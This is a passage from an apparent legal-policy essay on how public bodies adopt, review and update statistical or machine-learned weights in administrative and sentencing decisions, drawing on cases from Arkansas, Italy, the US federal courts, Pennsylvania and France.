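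|---|---|---|---|
| A statute that states the weights | Drug quantities that trigger minimum sentences | Anyone who can persuade a legislator | A new statute |
| Agency rulemaking | Hours of home care in Arkansas | Anyone, during the comment period | A new rule, normally with new comments |
| A sentencing commission | The federal sentencing guidelines | Anyone, in writing or at a hearing | A vote of the commission, which the legislature can block |
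| A mandate that leaves the weights to experts | Tennessee's requirement of a "validated" risk tool | Only the people the agency or developer chooses to consult | A new version from the developer |

A statute has the strongest democratic authority but can be very slow to correct. In 1986 Congress set a five-year minimum sentence for dealing in 500 grams of powder cocaine or 5 grams of crack, so a gram of crack counted 100 times as much as a gram of powder. The U.S. Sentencing Commission tried to treat the two drugs equally in its guidelines in 1995, but Congress blocked the change. Congress did not raise the crack threshold until 2010, when it set it at 28 grams, still a ratio of about 18 to 1. The original weight lasted 24 years even though anyone could read it and find out who had voted for it. Few legislators would want to debate each of the dozens of weights in a prison risk tool.

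### The Arkansas home care formula

ARChoices, a Medicaid programme in Arkansas, pays for attendants who help disabled people at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. For about 17 years, nurses decided how many hours each person needed, commonly up to 56 a week, according to a case summary by Midpage (2017), a legal research site. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced the nurses' discretion with a system called Resource Utilization Groups. It sorted people into tiers by their answers to an assessment, and each tier had a fixed number of hours.

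Recipients sued, alleging that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43 per cent (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, Justia). They described going without food, lying in soiled clothes and missing treatments.

The recipients challenged how the Department had adopted the new method. Arkansas agencies must give public notice before adopting a rule. The Department had announced a rulemaking in late 2015 to renew and combine two care programmes, but the recipients said the notice did not mention the new method, so nobody who read it would have known to object to a formula. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the recipients, because they were likely to show that the Department had not substantially complied with the notice requirement. The court did not decide whether the tiers were fair. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*,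 by contrast, the Idaho judge found the state's formula itself too unreliable.

On 14 May 2018 trial judge Wendell Griffen barred the Department from using the formula until it had properly adopted it. *Arkansas Administrative Rules*, the state's official register, lists a new rule on the tiers dated four days later. The Department had adopted this rule through an emergency procedure that requires no advance notice, and the rule kept the same method. Griffen suspended the emergency rule and held the Department in contempt.

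The Department then took public comments, held five hearings and adopted a permanent rule, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, and Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October. In April 2019 the state Supreme Court reversed the contempt order by 5 votes to 2. According to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the court reasoned that the emergency rule was itself validly made, so the Department had obeyed the judge's order. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented because the Department had offered no evidence of an emergency. It had not shown, for example, that it had asked the federal Medicaid agency whether it could allocate hours another way.

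The case shows that a procedural victory may change little. The formula failed because the public had no proper notice of it, but the same formula became lawful again within days. The emergency route also let the Department bypass the objections at issue in the lawsuit.

The Department did have a practical problem, because by the autumn almost 2,400 applications and more than 2,800 overdue reassessments were waiting. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented the recipients, replied that nurses could simply have gone back to deciding. An official rejected that option in an email that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quoted.

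Rulemaking still let recipients see the method and criticise it in public, and state legislators had to approve it. The Department switched to a different method in January 2019, though nothing shows that the hearings caused this. Legal Aid soon heard from about 30 people whom the new assessment had removed from the programme, some because their needs were too extensive for the programme. At least some changes to such assessments now go through the ordinary rulemaking procedure. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Notice of Rule Making* gave the public 30 days to comment on revisions to the state's assessment manual, which were due to take effect on 1 September 2026.

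### Algorithms as administrative rules in Italy

Italian judges reached a similar problem by asking what kind of legal object an algorithm is. Under a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used software to assign newly hired teachers to posts. The software was supposed to follow the teachers' merit ranking and preferences. Some teachers with years of service got posts hundreds of kilometres from home that they had not asked for, while others who ranked lower got their first choices, and nobody could explain why.

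The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers in April 2019 (judgment 2270). It had no objection to automation for standardised decisions that involve no discretion, and even encouraged it. But it held that the technical rule inside an algorithm is still a general administrative rule, which people write and the machine merely applies. Fasano, in *Le decisioni automatizzate nella pubblica amministrazione* (*Automated Decisions in Public Administration*), sets out what follows from this:

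- The public must be able to know who wrote the rule, how they developed it, what priorities it assigns and which data it treats as relevant.
- The agency must attach an explanation that translates the formula into the legal rule behind it.
- A court must be able to review whether the rule is logical and reasonable.

The "priorities" include the weights, so an Italian agency could not have kept them secret as the maker of COMPAS did. Monterossi points out in *Algorithmic Decisions and Transparency* that the agency must also test and update the rule continually.

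In December 2019 the Council added to these requirements in judgment 8472. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026), in *Italy*, summarise the requirements as transparency, human involvement and non-discrimination. An official must be able to check the automated decision and either confirm or reject it. Parliament has since written similar principles into Law 132 of 2025, under which AI may support public administration but a person remains solely responsible for the decision. The law also reserves the interpretation of law and the assessment of evidence to judges.

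The Italian approach is stronger than Arkansas's on review but weaker on participation. An Italian court can ask whether a formula makes sense, while the Arkansas court asked whether the Department had announced its formula. However, Italy's general law on administrative procedure exempts general administrative acts from its participation rules, so treating an algorithm as such an act gives no one a right to comment before an agency adopts it.

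The reasoning also fits learned weights imperfectly, because the teachers' software applied rules that people had written in advance. *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (*AI Systems in the Case Law*; Benelli, 2025) collects Italian case law that distinguishes such software from machine learning, which does more than apply preset parameters. If a computer calculated the weights, people only partly wrote the rule. The best answer is that an agency adopts the weights when it uses them. A judge could then review the human choices, for example by asking whether the target matches the statute's purpose and whether the sample resembles the people the agency scores.

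### How the federal sentencing guidelines got their numbers

The closest precedent for enacting weights drawn from past decisions is the federal sentencing guidelines, which took effect in 1987. Congress had created the Sentencing Commission in 1984 and ordered it to write the guidelines. The commissioners disagreed about the purpose of punishment, so they started from existing practice. Their staff analysed about 10,000 pre-sentence reports, along with other records, to estimate how long people had served for different kinds of offence.

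The commissioners then deliberately changed some of the numbers. They raised sentences for economic crimes such as fraud and tax evasion because they thought judges had been granting probation too often. They also raised drug sentences to fit the minimums that Congress had set in 1986. Setting the initial numbers resembled fitting a model to judgments, but such a model could not have produced the later changes, because the records cannot show that judges were too lenient towards tax evaders. Critics have complained ever since that the Commission gave too few reasons for individual numbers, so weights set by a commission are not necessarily well explained.

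John Mistretta, a federal defendant, argued that Congress had given too much of its power to the Sentencing Commission. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by 8 votes to 1 in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989). Congress may let another body fill in the details if it gives that body an "intelligible principle" to follow. Congress had specified the purposes of sentencing and the form of the guidelines, and had listed seven factors about offences and eleven about offenders for the Commission to consider. Justice Scalia dissented. He accepted that officials often make policy while carrying out a law, but he called the Commission a "junior-varsity Congress" because it only made rules and had no law to carry out.

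The guidelines bound judges until *United States v. Booker* (2005). A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of a crack offence for which the guidelines allowed at most 21 years and 10 months. The judge then found that he had dealt in a much larger quantity and sentenced him to 30 years. The Supreme Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial, because a mandatory rule had raised the maximum based on a fact that no jury had found. To fix this, the Court made the guidelines advisory.

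Under *Booker*, a mandatory points table with learned weights would violate the Sixth Amendment if it raised the maximum sentence based on facts found by a judge, even if a legislature had enacted the table openly. In *Kimbrough v. United States* (2007), the Court also allowed judges to depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the 100-to-1 weight for crack relative to powder cocaine. A judge can therefore reject an advisory weight on policy grounds, without finding anything unusual about the defendant.

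The Commission can amend the guidelines every year. It publishes its proposals, takes comments and sends the final amendments to Congress by 1 May. They take effect on 1 November unless Congress passes a law to stop them. This is much faster than waiting for a statute.

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, also favours having a sentencing commission adopt risk tools. The 2017 draft of its Model Penal Code, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing* (Villasenor and Foggo, 2020), endorses statistical tools for estimating the risk of reoffending and says a commission may build a tool into the sentencing guidelines once it is "sufficiently reliable". A commission is a sensible choice because it has data, staff and a public procedure. But reliability is a standard for predictions, so under this wording a commission could adopt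 a tool that predicts well but gives youth a weight that the sentencing law does not support.

### Pennsylvania's hearings and France's DataJust

A commission's public procedure can change a learned tool, as it did in Pennsylvania. In 2010 the state's legislature ordered its sentencing commission to adopt a risk assessment for judges. Early drafts used prior arrests and the county that handled the case, both of which can act as proxies for race. The commission published proposals and held hearings around the state in 2017 and 2018, where speakers overwhelmingly opposed the tool. The version it adopted in 2019 uses prior convictions instead of arrests and leaves out the county. It flags people whose risk looks unusually low or high so that the judge can ask for more information about them.

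Many objectors had asked the commission to adopt no tool at all, which it could not do without disobeying the legislature, and the final version still counts age and gender. The process also took about ten years. Even so, people who expected the weights to harm them could object to specific factors before any judge used the tool, which nobody could do with COMPAS.

The French government approved the calculation of weights but never adopted any. On 27 March 2020, it issued a decree allowing the justice ministry to develop DataJust. The software was to extract the facts and the sums awarded from 2017–2019 appeal rulings on personal injury, and to help produce an indicative scale of compensation. Opponents challenged the decree, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld it on 30 December 2021. The ministry dropped the project within weeks because it was too complex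 and would have needed far more resources to produce good results.

The data had an obvious weakness because it came from appeals. Most injury claims settle or end in the first court that hears them, so appealed cases are unusual, and a scale fitted to them might be wrong for other claimants. Someone at a public hearing on the method could have pointed this out before the ministry spent two years on it.

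The decree was also narrower than its opponents' concerns. It gave the ministry permission to process personal data. A separate decision would have been needed on whether judges should use the resulting figures and how much a lost finger should count compared with a lost job. A legal basis for training a model therefore does not provide a legal basis for enacting its weights.

### When the law leaves the weights to a developer

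Many American legislatures have required or encouraged risk tools without choosing any weights. Kentucky's sentencing statute requires judges to consider the results of a risk and needs assessment. Tennessee's requires pre-sentence reports to use a "validated" one. Nishi, in *Privatizing Sentencing*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that such statutes give private companies a share of the power to sentence:

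1. Developers make policy choices when they build a tool. They decide whether reoffending means an arrest or a conviction, over how many years to count it, which factors to include and where high risk begins.
2. Judges cannot see these choices, and the apparent objectivity of a number encourages them to rely on it.
3. So private developers influence sentences without the constitutional controls that apply to officials.

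The first step is hard to dispute. The evidence for the second is mixed, because the field studies found that judges often depart from scores. Nishi's example is Paul Zilly, a Wisconsin man who had agreed to a plea deal of one year in jail for theft. After seeing Zilly's COMPAS score, the judge rejected the deal and imposed two years in prison. The judge later reduced the sentence and said that without COMPAS the original sentence would probably have been a year and a half. Nishi admits that this is an anecdote, but by the judge's own estimate the score added about six months.

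Nishi applies the private delegation doctrine, which limits how far a legislature can hand public power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers and miners make labour agreements binding on the rest of their local industry. Four years later it upheld a revised law under which local boards of producers only proposed minimum prices, and a public commission could approve, change or reject them. Courts have since looked mainly at government oversight and conflicts of interest.

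Both tests raise doubts about risk tools. In *General Electric v. New York State Department of Labor* (1991), a federal appeals court objected when an agency with discretion to set wage rates just copied privately negotiated ones. A state that installs a vendor's weights without examining them is in much the same position, while one that reviews each weight and can change it looks more like the coal commission.

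The conflict of interest is less clear. Developers and judges both want accurate forecasts, but Nishi suggests that a company may prefer to overstate risk, because a "low-risk" person who commits a new crime harms its reputation, while a harmless person kept in prison attracts no attention. This is plausible, but Nishi offers no evidence that any developer has overstated risk for this reason.

Nishi does not expect courts to strike down risk tools on this ground, and courts have even less reason to do so after *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). In that case, the Supreme Court approved an arrangement in which a private company calculates the figures for a telephone subsidy fund, because the public agency keeps control of the decision. The argument is more useful to legislators. Nishi wants them to strengthen the statutes so that judges can understand the scores and apply them critically.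 Publishing the points, as the PSA's developers did, ends the secrecy, but a private foundation still chose the outcomes that tool predicts.

### Control of the cut-offs

A public body can adopt every weight and still leave someone else to set the most important numbers, the cutoff scores between risk categories. *The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment* (2019), by Solow-Niederman, Choi and Van den Broeck, examines a 2018 California law that would have replaced money bail with risk assessment. The law used the categories of low, medium and high risk but did not set the cutoffs between them. Voters rejected it in 2020 before it took effect.

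Solow-Niederman and colleagues examine how such a law divides power between the state and its counties. A single statewide cut-off treats people with equal scores alike. But the same score can mean a different risk in a rural county than in Los Angeles, and counties have different jails and services. If each county sets its own cut-off, it can account for these differences, but a defendant may then be released in one county and kept in jail in the next. Solow-Niederman and colleagues ask legislators to decide deliberately how to divide this power.

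The law professor Jessica Eaglin, whom Nishi quotes, regards a cut-off as a judgment about how much risk society should accept without stepping in. If that is right, the judgment belongs most naturally in a statute, in terms that legislators can debate. A statute could, for instance, allow judges throughout a state to order weekly reporting only if the chance of a missed hearing is above 25 per cent. Local statisticians would then only work out which score corresponds to 25 per cent in their county, and they would have to publish the calculation.

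### Should machines write the specific rules?

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett would let machines do much more. Their article *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) starts from a familiar trade-off. A fixed rule is clear in advance but ignores unusual circumstances, while a standard such as "drive carefully" allows for them but may leave drivers to find out in court what it required. Casey and Niblett's proposal can be put in three steps:

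1. Machines will increasingly be able to predict which conduct best serves a law's objective in each situation.
2. They will also be able to tell people immediately, for example by displaying a speed limit for this driver, on this road, in this weather.
3. So lawmakers could enact only the objective and leave machines to turn it into specific instructions, which Casey and Niblett call microdirectives.

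Machine-learned weights have considerable appeal in legal rules. People would know in advance what the law required of them, and the requirement would fit their situation. Legislatures would no longer have to guess at numbers that can be estimated better from data.

The usual objection is that setting weights is a political choice. This objection is strongest against the last step, because most laws have several objectives. A speed limit balances deaths against travel time, and a machine cannot calculate the best speed until somebody has decided how many hours of delay are worth accepting to prevent one death, a ratio that is itself a weight. Ana's county faced the same problem when it set its cut-off, because it could not learn from court records how much worse a missed hearing is than a needless order. Casey and Niblett leave the choice of objectives to human lawmakers, but if the objective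 has to include all these ratios, lawmakers will still do much of the work that machines were supposed to take over.

The objection can also rule out too much. Agencies routinely make political choices when they set pollutant limits and benefit rates. If each choice needed a vote in the legislature, much of modern government would stop, and *Mistretta* would be wrong. It is more reasonable to require that a publicly accountable body make the choice after hearing objections. Microdirectives make this difficult because there would be too many to discuss. A hearing could cover the objective, the ratios, the method and a sample of the results, but not every speed limit set for a particular driver in particular conditions.

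The proposal is much more convincing where a law has one measurable objective that hardly anyone disputes. An example might be a timetable for inspecting lifts, if the only aim is to find dangerous faults with a fixed number of inspectors.

### Does retraining amend the law?

Approved weights go out of date, so somebody will want to refit the model. Suppose the county enacts its bail points and refits the model on new records a year later. The fitted weights change slightly, and the county rounds the new weights as before, by dividing them by 0.5 and rounding the results.

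| Factor | Old weight | Old points | New weight | New points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior missed date | 0.8 | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Under 23 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Employed | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

If 2 points lead to weekly reporting, an unemployed 30-year-old who missed a court date no longer has to report, while an unemployed 20-year-old who has never missed one now does. Chance differences between two years of records could easily produce changes of this size. If a legislator had proposed the same change, people would have called it an amendment.

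Supporters of automatic updating can answer that the county approved a method, and that the new points are what the method now produces. Legislatures do pass laws like this, and many benefits rise each year with prices without a vote on the new amounts. But a price index changes all the amounts in the same proportion, and anyone can check the arithmetic. A refitted model can reverse the order of two factors, so people can learn much less about what they will face from the approved method.

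Pennsylvania's Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017). A statute required doctors to rate injured workers' impairments using the most recent edition of an American Medical Association guide, and a low rating could limit a worker's benefits. The court struck down the requirement because it let a private association change the law whenever it issued a new edition. In 2018 the legislature responded by naming a specific edition. By the same reasoning, a Pennsylvania statute that required "the latest version" of a private company's risk tool would risk being struck down. A statute that named version 1.3 would be safer, but the legislature would have to amend it to adopt version 1.4.

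France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, considered models that keep learning while in use when senators challenged a data protection bill (*Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*, 2018). As Monterossi explains, the senators argued that an agency using such a model would lose control of its own rules, because the model constantly revises them. The court upheld the bill on the condition that the agency understands how the system works and changes well enough to explain it to the person affected. An agency therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

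Villasenor and Foggo believed in 2020 that self-adapting risk tools were not yet widespread in criminal justice, but they were certain such tools would come. They propose that courts keep a snapshot of the algorithm and the data for each assessment, so that a defendant can challenge the version that produced the score. They also want consistency, so that people with substantially identical profiles do not get materially different results at different times. Keeping a snapshot takes little effort and is hard to argue against. Consistency is more difficult because a refit that corrects a wrong weight should change the results, so it works better as a reason to update on announced dates than as a reason to ban updates.

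Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud in 1999 and 2000, when the federal guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months. By his sentencing they recommended 70 to 87, and he got 70. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court held that using the harsher range violated the constitutional ban on increasing punishment retroactively, even though the guidelines were by then only advisory. If a commission built learned weights into its guidelines, a refit that raised the recommended sentence could probably not apply to earlier offences, so the commission would have to keep the old version running beside the new one for years.

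Requiring full approval for every change would also do harm. The Bureau of Prisons kept using PATTERN weights it knew came from miscoded data, partly because the attorney general had not approved the corrected ones. A better rule would match the procedure to the size of the change.

| Change | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|
| A programmer restores a weight that the software had copied wrongly | Publish the correction and tell the people affected |
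| A refit keeps the same factors, target and cut-offs and stays within limits approved in advance | Publish the new weights and the number of people who change category |
| A refit exceeds those limits | Notice, comments and a fresh decision |
| Someone adds a factor or changes the target or a cut-off | The full procedure used for the original weights |

The limits need to cover results as well as weights. In the county's refit, no weight moved by more than 0.2, yet two groups of defendants changed places. The county could allow a refit without a hearing only if, say, fewer than 2 per cent of defendants change category. It should measure that change from the last version the public had a chance to contest. Otherwise, ten refits that each moved just under 2 per cent of defendants could together put nearly a fifth of them in a different category without a hearing.
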